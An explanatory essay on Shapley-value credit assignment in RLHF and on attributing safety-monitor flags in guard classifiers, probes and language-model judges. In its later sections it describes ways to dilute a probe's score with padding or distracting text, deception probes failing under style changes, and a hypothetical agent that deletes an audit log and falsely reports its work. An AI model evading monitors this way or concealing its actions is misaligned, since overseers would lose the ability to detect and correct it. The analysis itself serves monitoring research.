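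A language model chooses one token at a time, so a 300-token response involves 300 choices. In the standard setup, the reward model's score arrives only after the last one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the penalty for drifting from the earlier model arrives at every token but contains no information about how to raise the score. The learning algorithm has to work out which choices affected the score, a problem called credit assignment. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 methods for solving it in language models, plus 13 related ones.

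PPO scores each choice by comparing the reward that arrives from that point on with a prediction from a second network, the critic. In the pasta example, sentences A, B and C had shares of 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The table shows how much reward is still to come when the language model starts each sentence.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score paid at the end | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Shapley shares paid along the way | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

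If PPO receives the whole score at the end of the response, the credit for "Hope that helps!" mostly reflects the quality of the explanation of boiling water. If another sample has a worse explanation and the same last line, that line gets less credit. A good critic removes some of this noise by predicting the effect of the earlier sentences. Averaging out the rest takes many samples, which slows training.

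Chan and colleagues proposed an early remedy, attention-based credit. A reward model computes attention weights, which set how much each token's internal representation contributes to the final one. They averaged these weights over the last layer and divided the score among the tokens in proportion to the averages. This takes almost no extra compute, because the reward model already computes the weights. But attention weights are never negative, so a phrase that lowers a positive score still receives a positive reward.

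### How SCAR divides the score

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, replaced the attention weights with Shapley values. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the response into units: tokens if it is very short, phrases from a grammatical parser if it is of medium length, and sentences if it is long.
2. Define $v(S)$ as the reward model's score for the prompt and the units in $S$, with blanks in place of the other units. Set $v(\emptyset)$ to 0.
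3. Estimate the shares with Owen values, so that the number of reward model calls grows with the square of the number of units instead of doubling with each one.
4. Pay each unit's share at the moment the language model finishes that unit.
5. Mix these payments with the usual reward at the end.

The reward at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$R_t = R_t^{\text{KL}} + \alpha R_t^{\text{shap}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y)$$

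Here $R_t^{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty for drifting, and $R_t^{\text{shap}}$ is the share of the unit that ends at token $t$, or zero if none does. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the standard reward, and with $\alpha = 1$ the shares replace the final score completely. Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for summaries and 0.8 for their other two tasks. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the pasta answer would earn 2 points after A, 0.4 after B and 1.1 after C. The points after C include the 0.7 that remains of the final score.

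Filling the gaps with blanks is a baseline rule. Cao and colleagues describe a different ideal, in which the language model being trained rewrites the missing units and $v(S)$ is the expected score. This is the conditional rule, with the language model's own writing as the background distribution. It would be hard to apply exactly, because a language model writes from left to right but would have to account for kept sentences that come after a gap.

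When $S$ is the opening of a response, its ideal value is the expected final score given the text so far, which PPO also trains its critic to predict. Replacing the missing text with blanks instead gives the score of an answer with holes in it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score partial texts meaningfully. A rule that only checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, for example, can't do this.

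In one example, a language model completes a film review that begins "While some scenes were". Shapley values assign most of the credit to words near the end, with 4.0 for "moving" and 2.2 for "powerful", while several words in "disturbing to sit through" receive negative shares. Attention-based credit assigns much of the reward to the final full stop.

### What SCAR achieved

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with the standard reward on three tasks, averaging results over five training runs. They also tried splitting the score evenly over all tokens.

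| Task | Language model | Reward at the end | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These numbers are scores from the reward model used to train each language model. SCAR is better at raising them, but a method that exploited the reward model's mistakes more efficiently would produce the same pattern. On film reviews, SCAR also earned more reward for a given amount of drift from the earlier model. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine improvement, but even a small drift can make a model worse.

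Comparing SCAR with an even split shows how much of its gain comes from spreading the reward at all, rather than from how the shares are chosen. The even split achieved about a third of SCAR's gain on film reviews and almost none of it on summaries. On instructions, it did worse than the standard reward. The choice of shares therefore seems to matter, at least for raising the score.

Language models acting as judges provide more independent evidence. They preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard training in 61.2% of comparisons, and its answers to instructions in 56.3%. Against attention-based credit, the figures were 60.3% and 54.9%. Each figure comes from about 1,000 comparisons, so the standard error is roughly 1.6 percentage points, and the choice of prompts is unlikely to have produced these preferences by chance. The judges did not compare SCAR with the even split.

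The extra reward model calls take a lot of compute when every token is a player. On summaries, a thousand training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as players and 7 with phrases, and the two versions reached similar rewards. Token-level SCAR gained less reward per GPU hour than attention-based credit, while phrase-level SCAR gained more than any of the alternatives. This comparison used a single run of each method.

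### Turning shares into positive weights

Koo and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, with tokens as players and a mask token in the gaps. They don't pay the SHAP or LIME values directly. They first apply a softmax, which turns the values into positive weights that add up to 1, and then multiply each weight by the score:

$$\text{reward}_i = r(x,y)\,\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

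The first row of the table uses the shares from their own example, "I like apples". The other two are hypothetical.

| Shares | Score | Rewards after the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32, 0.62, 1.17 | 2.1 | 0.45, 0.60, 1.05 |
| 3, 1, -2 | 2 | 1.75, 0.24, 0.01 |
| 1, -1, -2 | -2 | -1.69, -0.23, -0.08 |

In the second row, a token that lowered the score by 2 points receives a tiny reward instead of a penalty. The third row is worse because the score is negative, so the only token that raised it receives the largest penalty and the token that lowered it most receives the smallest. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so adding a constant to every score could reverse which tokens training encourages.

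The softmax also shrinks the differences between tokens' rewards in long responses, where most shares are small. A token with a share of 0.2 receives only 1.22 times as much reward as a token with a share of zero. The result is close to an even split, which did worse than the standard reward in Cao and colleagues' instruction-following experiment.

Koo and colleagues expected the explanation scores to be noisy, so they searched for the best weights for combining SHAP, LIME, attention and the final reward. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new set of weights using a statistical model of all the results so far. Each of the 25 trials trained the language model on only 80 samples and measured its average reward on held-out prompts. To save time, each trial resumed training from the best checkpoint so far. This makes the trials hard to compare, since a later set of weights could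 score well partly because it started from a better model.

The models were trained on two preference datasets. GPT-4 Turbo judged their responses against those of the model before reinforcement learning, and the win rates are corrected for length.

| Reward | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF wins | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
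| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP, optimised | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimised | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

On HH-RLHF, SHAP alone did not beat the standard reward's score, although it had a better win rate. On UltraFeedback, it had a higher score than the standard reward but a lower win rate. Koo and colleagues had not expected large gains from the explanations alone, and suggest that the standard reward led to overfitting on HH-RLHF.

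The optimised mixture of SHAP and LIME had the best scores on both datasets. Adding attention to it lowered every figure in the table, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues recognise that the search therefore had not found the best weights. Without knowing how much results vary between training runs, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between rows is due to chance.

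They also found that the critic's error was much lower with token rewards than with the standard reward, and describe this as more stable learning. Part of the reduction is automatic, because when the language model receives reward throughout a response, the critic has less left to predict near the end.

Both studies used a seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and the same reward model for HH-RLHF. In this setup, SCAR beat attention-based credit, while SHAP with a softmax scored lower than attention. One possible reason is that SCAR keeps negative shares and the softmax removes them. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation would need a direct test.

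### Does the best policy stay the same?

Changing the rewards could change what the language model ends up learning. Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR avoids this, in the sense that any language model that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the old one. The proof is short. Because the shares add up to $r(x,y)$, the total reward for a response is

$$\sum_t R_t = \sum_t R_t^{\text{KL}} + \alpha\, r(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, r(x,y) = \sum_t R_t^{\text{KL}} + r(x,y)$$

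which is the same total as before. If every response earns the same total, the best language model is the same too.

This argument uses only one property of Shapley values, which is that they add up to the score. It works equally well for an even split, for random shares that add up to the score, or for giving the whole score to the first token. The theorem therefore can't show that SCAR gives credit to the right units. Koo and colleagues base their version of the proof on SHAP and LIME values approximately adding up to the score, but the softmax makes the weights add up to 1 whatever the original values were.

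All three teams also appeal to a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. Under the theorem, an extra reward of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ can be added for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ without changing which policies are optimal, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. For a language model, the state is the text so far. The Shapley share of the first sentence doesn't have this form because it depends on sentences the model hasn't written yet. The attention version has the same problem because it uses the score and attention weights of the finished response.

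This matters because PPO credits a choice only with the rewards that come after it. Ignoring earlier rewards is harmless when the choice can't affect them, but with Shapley shares it can. Suppose the language model has written sentence A and is about to finish the pasta answer with one more sentence.

| Second sentence | Score of the answer | Paid for A | Paid for the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
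| B, on air pressure | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C, "Hope that helps!" | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A warmer closing line, worth 0.8 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

B gives the best answer, but half of the extra point it creates goes to A. PPO counts only the last column when learning which second sentence to write, so B's reward is no higher than C's and lower than the warmer closing line's. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the reward still to come is 1.0 for B and 1.2 for the warmer line, so training still favors the warmer line. In this example, training would favor B only if $\alpha$ were below 0.4.

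The theorem is therefore correct about which language model is best, but it doesn't guarantee that PPO will move towards that model. SCAR's results suggest that the distortion was smaller than the benefit on the three tasks tested. The distortion could be larger for long arguments, where much of a later step's value comes from completing earlier ones.

### When blank text has a score of its own

The shares add up to $r(x,y)$ only if the reward model gives an entirely blank response a score of 0. Usually it gives some other score, $b$. The SHAP package, which Cao and colleagues used, returns shares that add up to $r(x,y) - b$. Without a correction, the total reward for a response, excluding the penalty, becomes $r(x,y) - \alpha b$.

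This is harmless if $b$ is the same for every response to a prompt. But SCAR puts blanks where the missing tokens were, so a longer response leaves a longer blank text. If the reward model subtracts 0.01 points for each blank and $\alpha = 0.8$, a 300-token response earns a bonus of 2.4 points and a 100-token response earns 0.8. Training would then favor the longer response by 1.6 points even if the reward model scored both the same.

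Setting $v(\emptyset)$ to 0 by hand, as in SCAR's definition, corrects the total but spreads the blank text's score $b$ across the shares. With ordinary Shapley values, each of the $n$ units comes first in $1/n$ of the orderings, so each share changes by $b/n$. If the blank text scores -5 and the response has ten sentences, every share falls by 0.5. A sentence that adds 0.3 points to every coalition would then get a reward of -0.2. A developer can detect both problems by scoring blank texts of several lengths before training.

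### Using gradients instead of coalitions

Two newer methods avoid scoring coalitions. One, from *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much the score would change if a neutral token replaced each token in turn. It calculates the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each token's numerical representation, and multiplies it by the difference between that representation and the neutral token's. A single forward and backward pass covers all the tokens.

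This approximates removing one token from the complete text, so it miscounts interactions, as deleting one sentence at a time did in the pasta example. The gradient can also poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole word, because that is a large change.

Wu and colleagues tested the method, called P2T, on mathematics. They used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and gave more of a step's reward to tokens with larger estimated effects. They trained with GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how the response compares with the others. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 48.0% with GRPO alone, 50.6% with step rewards added, and 53.8% when P2T also distributed those rewards over the tokens.

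Two checks on P2T raise doubts about whether its token rewards identify the tokens that helped. P2T ignores the sign of each token's attribution, so in a correct step, the token that lowers the score most can earn the largest reward. Keeping the signs reduced accuracy to 52.6%. The choice of neutral token mattered even more. Accuracy was 53.8% with a padding token, 51.4% with zeros and 50.3% with an end-of-response marker. The last figure is slightly below the accuracy with step rewards alone, so an unsuitable neutral token removed the whole benefit of distributing those rewards across tokens.

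The policy invariance argument doesn't cover P2T, because P2T adds step rewards to every token's credit instead of dividing a fixed total. That may be desirable when the process reward model provides useful new information, but it makes the outcome depend on that model's quality. Accuracy was 50.0% with the weakest of the three process reward models for text.

The other method, DATC, also accounts for the planned training update. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the reward model's gradient to estimate whether making the chosen token more or less likely would raise the reward. They give more weight to tokens where the planned update should help and keep the average weight at 1. They compute the gradient on the actual response, so the reward model never has to score text with gaps. DATC increased GPU time by 5.7% to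 9.1%.

The table compares DATC with P2T and RED on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on general instructions. RED is an older method that rewards each token by how much the reward model's score changes when that token is added in reading order. The win rates come from two benchmarks of open-ended answers.

| Method | Reward model score | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
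| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC, weights shuffled | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% |

P2T did about as well as GRPO, so its success in mathematics didn't carry over to this task. RED did much worse, although it has the theoretical advantage that each reward depends only on the text so far. In the two-sentence example, it would give B 1 point and C 0.5, which is the right order. But it relies on the reward model's scores for unfinished answers, which standard preference training doesn't cover.

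In the last row, Hu and colleagues kept DATC's weights for each response but assigned them to random positions, and the gain disappeared. This shows that the weights have to be on the right tokens, which a comparison with GRPO alone could not establish. The same test would work for SCAR. Assigning the same shares to randomly chosen units would keep every total unchanged, so any loss of performance would have to come from moving the credit.

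DATC's advantage over GRPO varied between models. For a Qwen3 model that had already learned to follow instructions, the AlpacaEval win rate was 72.8% with GRPO and 73.7% with DATC, a difference smaller than the variation between DATC training runs. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 21.6% with GRPO and 27.1% with DATC, a larger gain than for the base version.

### Dividing credit among whole answers

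The difficulties with blanks disappear when the players are complete answers. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains language models that offer a user several suggestions at once, such as films to watch or solutions to a programming problem. The reward for a set is the value of its best suggestion. Any subset of suggestions is also a realistic set, and an empty set has zero value.

Suppose a user would rate three suggestions 5, 4 and 3. GRPO gives all three the full reward of 5, so the weaker suggestions benefit from the best one. The Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Ai and colleagues multiply them by the number of suggestions to get 7.5, 4.5 and 3, which keeps the average at 5. A simple formula based on the ranking gives the exact values without scoring every coalition.

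An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with Shapley values as rewards produced at least one working solution for 51.0% of programming problems, compared with 46.5% under GRPO. Rewarding only the best suggestion gave 41.8%, so withholding credit from the other suggestions does not by itself explain the gain. The programming result is easier to interpret than a higher reward model score because running the code shows directly whether a suggestion works.

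## Explaining why a safety monitor raised a flag

A flag shows that a monitor's score crossed a threshold, but not which part of the input raised the score. Researchers have applied Shapley values to guard classifiers more than to other monitors, because guard classifiers take ordinary text and return a probability. Some probes' scores can be divided exactly among parts of the input, but the result is easy to misread. Language model judges are harder to explain, because their scores are noisy and the steps of a transcript depend on one another.

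### Marking SHAP against a list of harmful words

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LEG, a small guard classifier that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the label. To compare LEG with SHAP and LIME, Islam and Surdeanu trained a similar classifier without the word-marking part and used the two methods to explain its decisions.

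For SHAP, they masked different subsets of a prompt's tokens and recorded how the predicted probability of "unsafe" changed. They added up the SHAP values of the tokens in each word and counted the word as unsafe if the total exceeded a threshold, which they tuned on separate data. They measured success by F1, which is high only if a method marks most of the right words and few wrong ones. The table shows the larger version of each model, trained and tested on the same dataset.

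| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Classifier trained only to mark words | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

SHAP matched the reference words better than LIME did, but far worse than the trained methods. Those reference words came from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. If both replies agreed with the prompt's true label, they kept the words that both replies listed. LEG learned from thousands of labels made this way, while SHAP used them only to set its threshold. Training on these labels gives a method an advantage, because the test measures how well it reproduces GPT-4o-mini's choices.

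The labels are also only moderately reliable. A human expert marked 50 prompts from each dataset, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini was between 0.44 and 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many disagreements were about where a phrase ended, such as "kill" versus "kill someone".

A larger problem is that the words listed as harmful can differ from the words a classifier uses. Islam and Surdeanu give the example "How to kill a computer process?", which contains nothing harmful. If a classifier wrongly flags it because of "kill", a correct explanation has to mark "kill", and the F1 score will count that as a mistake. Faithful explanations therefore score lower on this test when the classifier is worse.

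Using one threshold for all prompts also puts SHAP at a disadvantage. Suppose any one of several harmful words is enough to raise the probability from 0 to 1. If a prompt contains one such word, its share is 1, but if it contains ten, each gets 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 would catch the single word and miss all ten. Dividing the log-odds instead of the probability would reduce this effect when each extra word still raises the log-odds.

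Islam and Surdeanu tested whether the words LEG marked affected its own decisions. Masking the three words it marked most confidently cut the F1 of its safe/unsafe decisions from 87.8 to 37.8 on AEGIS2.0, but only from 88.0 to 77.7 on WildGuardMix. They don't report the same test for the words SHAP marked or for words chosen at random. The F1 scores in the table therefore show that SHAP is poor at finding words GPT-4o-mini considers harmful, but not that it misdescribes the classifier.

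### When a false alarm comes down to one word

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained the language model RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on news sites. It classified about 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but 118 of its 314 flags were false alarms. They explained selected errors with SHAP and with integrated gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes along a path from a blank input to the real one.

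In the false alarms, SHAP sometimes gave most of the credit to a single word, such as a swear word or a piece of political jargon, that wasn't toxic in context. One of the comments was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". Integrated gradients spread the credit over more words. Dhara and Sheth describe SHAP's focus on single words as a serious weakness on misclassified comments, but they also conclude that the classifier follows explicit lexical cues closely. If that conclusion is right, their criticism of SHAP is mostly wrong. When a classifier wrongly flags a comment because of one word, a correct explanation gives that word most of the credit. Spreading the credit would make the classifier look more sensitive to context than it is.

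A large share still doesn't prove that the word caused the flag. In this hypothetical case, the classifier flags any comment with log-odds above 0.

| Present | Log-odds of toxicity |
|---|---|
| neither | -4 |
| trigger word only | 3 |
| rest of the comment only | 1 |
| both | 2 |

The trigger word raises the score by 7 when it is added first and by 1 when it is added second, so its share is 4. The rest of the comment has a share of 2. Without the word, the comment scores 1 and the classifier still flags it, though a moderator who saw these shares would probably blame the word. Most of the word's share comes from its effect on an otherwise empty comment, which no user would post.

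Replacing the word with a neutral one and scoring the comment again would show which explanation is right for each false alarm. Dhara and Sheth discuss selected examples and don't report such a test, so either explanation remains possible. The lexical one seems more likely to me because simple classifiers often learn this kind of shortcut.

### Dividing a probe's score among positions

A probe needs one list of numbers, but a language model produces a list for every token. Many probes therefore use the average. If $h_t$ is the activation at position $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the log-odds of a linear probe are

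$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t + b \;=\; b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{w \cdot h_t}{T}$$

The score is already a sum with one term per position. Let the positions be the players, and replace the activation at an absent position with the average activation $\mu$ from a background collection. Adding position $t$ then changes the score by the same amount in every coalition, so its Shapley value is exactly

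$$\phi_t = \frac{w \cdot (h_t - \mu)}{T}$$

This is also the marginal share if the replacements are activations from other texts and their average is $\mu$. The calculation requires no sampling and no further runs of the language model. Coloring each word of the text by its value may not be enough to explain the flag.

The players in this calculation are activations, not words. A language model computes the activation at each position from that token and all the earlier ones, so a word affects the activations at its own position and every later one. If a user asks how to "kill the process", for example, replacing "kill" with "stop" can change the probe's terms for "the" and "process" as well as for the verb.

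| Position | "kill the process" | "stop the process" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| "the" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "process" | -1.4 | -0.2 | -1.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | -0.2 | 1.4 |

The position of "kill" has a value of 2.0, but changing the word lowers the score by only 1.4. The language model's predictions at the verb can't take into account the harmless noun that follows. The correction comes at "process", which has a value of -1.4, mostly because of its combination with "kill". A reader of the colored text would think "process" lowers the score on its own, although it makes little difference after "stop".

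To divide the score among words, the analyst has to change the words and run the language model again for each coalition. These runs take much more compute than the probe, and the analyst again has to choose what to put in place of the removed words.

The simple formula does not hold under the conditional rule. Later activations carry much information about earlier ones, so the rule divides the credit between the position with the evidence and its neighbours.

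Averaging also lets someone hide a harmful request from the probe by surrounding it with padding, and the position shares don't show this. If ten tokens each have $w \cdot h_t = 20$ and the rest have 0, the average is 5 in a text of 40 tokens and 0.5 in a text of 400. The padding lowers the score only by making the text longer. With $\mu = 0$, its share is zero at every position, because the formula keeps the length fixed instead of treating it as a player.

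### Probes with attention, and scores for single tokens

Other probes learn which positions to emphasise. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, used a probe of this kind to detect when a model had relied on a hint in its prompt. The classifier in LEG also uses attention to combine tokens. In its simplest form, the score is

$$b + \sum_t \alpha_t\,(u \cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{a \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{a \cdot h_s}}$$

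where $u$ determines what counts as evidence and $a$ determines how much weight it gets. The terms $\alpha_t(u \cdot h_t)$ add up to the score, apart from the constant, but they are not Shapley values. The weights must add up to 1, so changing one activation changes the weight of all the others.

In a two-position example, the first position has evidence of 8 and an attention term $e^{a \cdot h}$ of 1, while the second has no evidence and an attention term of 3. An absent position has no evidence and an attention term of 1. When both positions are present, the first has a quarter of the weight, so the score is 2. When only the first is present, it has half the weight, so the score is 4. The score is 0 when only the second is present or when the text is empty.

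| Position | Term in the sum | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 3 |
| second | 0 | -1 |

The second position lowers the score by drawing attention away from the first. Only the Shapley values show this, which is useful to a developer who wants to know whether distracting text could get a harmful message past the probe. But these values are still assigned to positions, so they have the same problem of context carried over from earlier words.

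*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety monitor called SIREN. It selects the activations in each layer of a language model that are most useful for detecting harm, averages them over the text, and passes the averages to a small neural network. On seven public datasets, its average F1 was higher than that of guard classifiers built from the same language models. To score a single token, Jiao and colleagues skip the averaging and pass that token's activations to the same network.

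The justification for scoring each token separately with SIREN's network assumes that a text's score is the average of its tokens' scores. That would be true of a linear classifier, but SIREN's network isn't linear, so the two can differ. Suppose a network outputs 0 for inputs up to 2, and the excess over 2 for anything larger. Two tokens with values of 0 and 4 average 2, so the text scores 0, although the second token scores 2 on its own. A reviewer would see a harmful token in a text that the network scores as harmless.

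SIREN's token scores are therefore not shares of the score for the whole text. The network also learned from activations averaged over whole texts, and activations at single tokens vary much more, so some of the token scores rely on extrapolation. The evidence for them is a word cloud of the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. It shows that the scores are sensible on the whole, but it can't show which token was responsible for a flag.

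### Style in place of deception

Shapley values can divide a probe's score exactly even when the probe measures the wrong thing. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to tell honest answers from deceptive ones, using Google's Gemma 3 models. The main dataset used one system prompt to request true answers and another to request deliberately false ones. The probes had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.998 on new examples of the same kind.

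Kumar then asked the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as slang, Shakespearean English or pirate speech. For the largest model, the probe's average ROC-AUC fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. In a later experiment, a probe trained the same way on a different layer of that model averaged about 0.92 on those styles, so the size of the failure depends heavily on the layer. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four to 0.983.

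This probably happened because the two system prompts changed how the model wrote as well as whether it lied. If style and deception always occur together in the training data, like the citations and reference lists in the earlier example, a probe that detects either one fits the data equally well, and we can't tell from conditional shares which one it uses. We could tell from marginal shares if style and deception were separate inputs, but a real probe's input is a list of activations with no such labels.

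Splitting the probe's score across token positions doesn't help either. Kumar's probes use only the activation at the last token of an answer, so that token would receive the whole score. To find the confound, a developer has to collect answers in which style and deception vary separately, as Kumar did.

Even the improved probes may not detect deception itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie, and the original probes detected these as easily as real lies. Kumar acknowledges that the probes may be detecting the instruction, and that those trained on more styles may just detect it more reliably.

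### Noisy scores from language model judges

No published study appears to have used Shapley values to explain a language model judge's score for an agent's transcript. The closest work explains agents rather than judges. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) gives an agent different subsets of its tools and uses Shapley values to measure how much each tool contributes to the agent's response. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies Shapley values to the steps of an agent's skills. The rest of this section therefore mostly describes what a study of judges would have to address.

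A judge can give the same transcript different scores on different runs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) repeated an evaluation after a change to the software that ran the judge. The judge reached the same verdict in 392 cases, apparently out of 400, but reported the same confidence in only 267, and it never reproduced its written rationale word for word. A Shapley calculation needs the confidence score, which was less stable than the verdict.

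Every contribution is a difference between two scores, so it is noisier than either score alone. If a judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 5 between runs, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 7.1. A step that adds 5 points is then hard to tell from one that adds nothing. Scoring each version of the transcript eight times and averaging reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 2.5. If the developer can see the probability that the judge assigns to each possible rating, using the expected rating removes the noise from sampling a single one, but not the effect of a software change.

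One could ask the judge which step was to blame. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested what judges rely on when they answer this question, by editing transcripts whose faulty step was already known. Rewording the agent's reasoning at that step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that the judges weren't reacting to particular phrases. But a judge could be good at finding an agent's mistakes and still explain a suspicion score inaccurately.

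### Why removing a step can mislead

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the transcript has four steps:

1. The agent lists the largest files.
2. It opens the folder that contains the audit log.
3. It deletes the audit log.
4. It checks that the log is gone, then tells the user that it removed only temporary files.

The judge gives the whole transcript a suspicion score of 85. To measure how much step 3, the deletion of the audit log, contributes to that score, an analyst removes the step and runs the judge again. The score falls only to 65, because the deletion can still be inferred from step 4, which refers to the missing log and contains the false report. By this measure, the deletion contributes 20 points.

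Other ways of filling the gap also have problems. A note reading "step removed" might raise the suspicion score, since the judge is meant to detect concealment. The marginal rule would replace step 3 with a step from an unrelated transcript, such as booking a flight, and the judge would then score an incoherent record. Under the conditional rule, a language model would write a new step 3 based on the other steps. Because the log is present in step 2 and gone in step 4, the model would probably write the deletion back in. The score would hardly change, so the deletion would seem to contribute almost nothing when the other steps are present.

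Ordinary Shapley values include these awkward cases because they average over all orders. Steps 1 and 2 are always present and score 10 on their own, and steps 3 and 4 are the players. Adding step 3 without step 4 raises the score to 70.

| Order of arrival | Step 3 adds | Step 4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| step 3, then step 4 | 60 | 15 |
| step 4, then step 3 | 20 | 55 |
| Average | 40 | 35 |

The Shapley values make the false report look almost as important as the deletion. Half of this result comes from an ordering in which the agent checks on a deletion that hasn't happened.

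### Adding steps in the order they happened

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow the analyst to give some orders more weight than others. If $w(\pi)$ is the weight of order $\pi$, and the weights add up to 1, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{players up to and including } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\big]$$

Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Unequal weights break the symmetry property but keep the other three, so the shares still add up to the full difference in score.

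For a transcript, all the weight can go to the order in which the steps happened. Each step's share is then the change in score when it arrives:

$$\phi_t = v(\{1,\dots,t\}) - v(\{1,\dots,t-1\})$$

In the example, the judge gives a score of 2 to the task alone, and scores of 5, 10, 70 and 85 after steps one to four.

| Step | Score after the step | Share |
|---|---|---|
| task only | 2 | |
| 1. Lists files | 5 | 3 |
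| 2. Opens the log folder | 10 | 5 |
| 3. Deletes the log | 70 | 60 |
| 4. Gives a false report | 85 | 15 |

The shares add up to 83, the difference between 85 and 2. If the judge raises a flag at 50, the deletion triggers it. Given the noise described earlier, the shares of 3 and 5 could easily be zero unless the analyst averages several runs, but the share of 60 could not.

This takes five different inputs for four steps, compared with 16 for ordinary Shapley values. Every input is a transcript that could have existed, because the agent might have stopped there. *ReCast* (2026) describes a similar procedure for finding the first mistake in a transcript. Its judge receives longer and longer openings of the transcript, so that later events can't influence its decision about an earlier step. SIREN can produce the same kind of score as text arrives, by averaging the activations up to each token.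 The differences between successive scores are time-ordered shares and need no extra runs of the language model.

An incomplete transcript can still cause problems if the judge expects a finished one. The judge in *trajectory-judge* had to look for stopping too early, among other faults, and reported it 44 times. Telling the judge that the agent is still working should help. Otherwise, the last step may receive credit just for finishing the task.

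Frye and colleagues use the conditional rule, so $v(\{1,\dots,t\})$ is the expected final score given the first $t$ steps, not the score of those steps alone. An analyst could estimate it by having the agent continue from that point many times and averaging the scores of the completed transcripts. Suppose agents that open the log folder often go on to tamper with the log, and agents that delete the log usually lie about it.

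| Step | Share from the score so far | Expected final score | Share from the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| task only | | 8 | |
| 1. Lists files | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2. Opens the log folder | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| 3. Deletes the log | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 4. Gives a false report | 15 | 85 | 5 |

Opening the folder now has a larger share because of what it usually leads to, and the false report has a smaller share because it was expected. The expected score is useful for deciding when to interrupt an agent. The score so far is better for explaining a flag, because using it avoids blaming the agent at step 2 for something it hasn't done yet.

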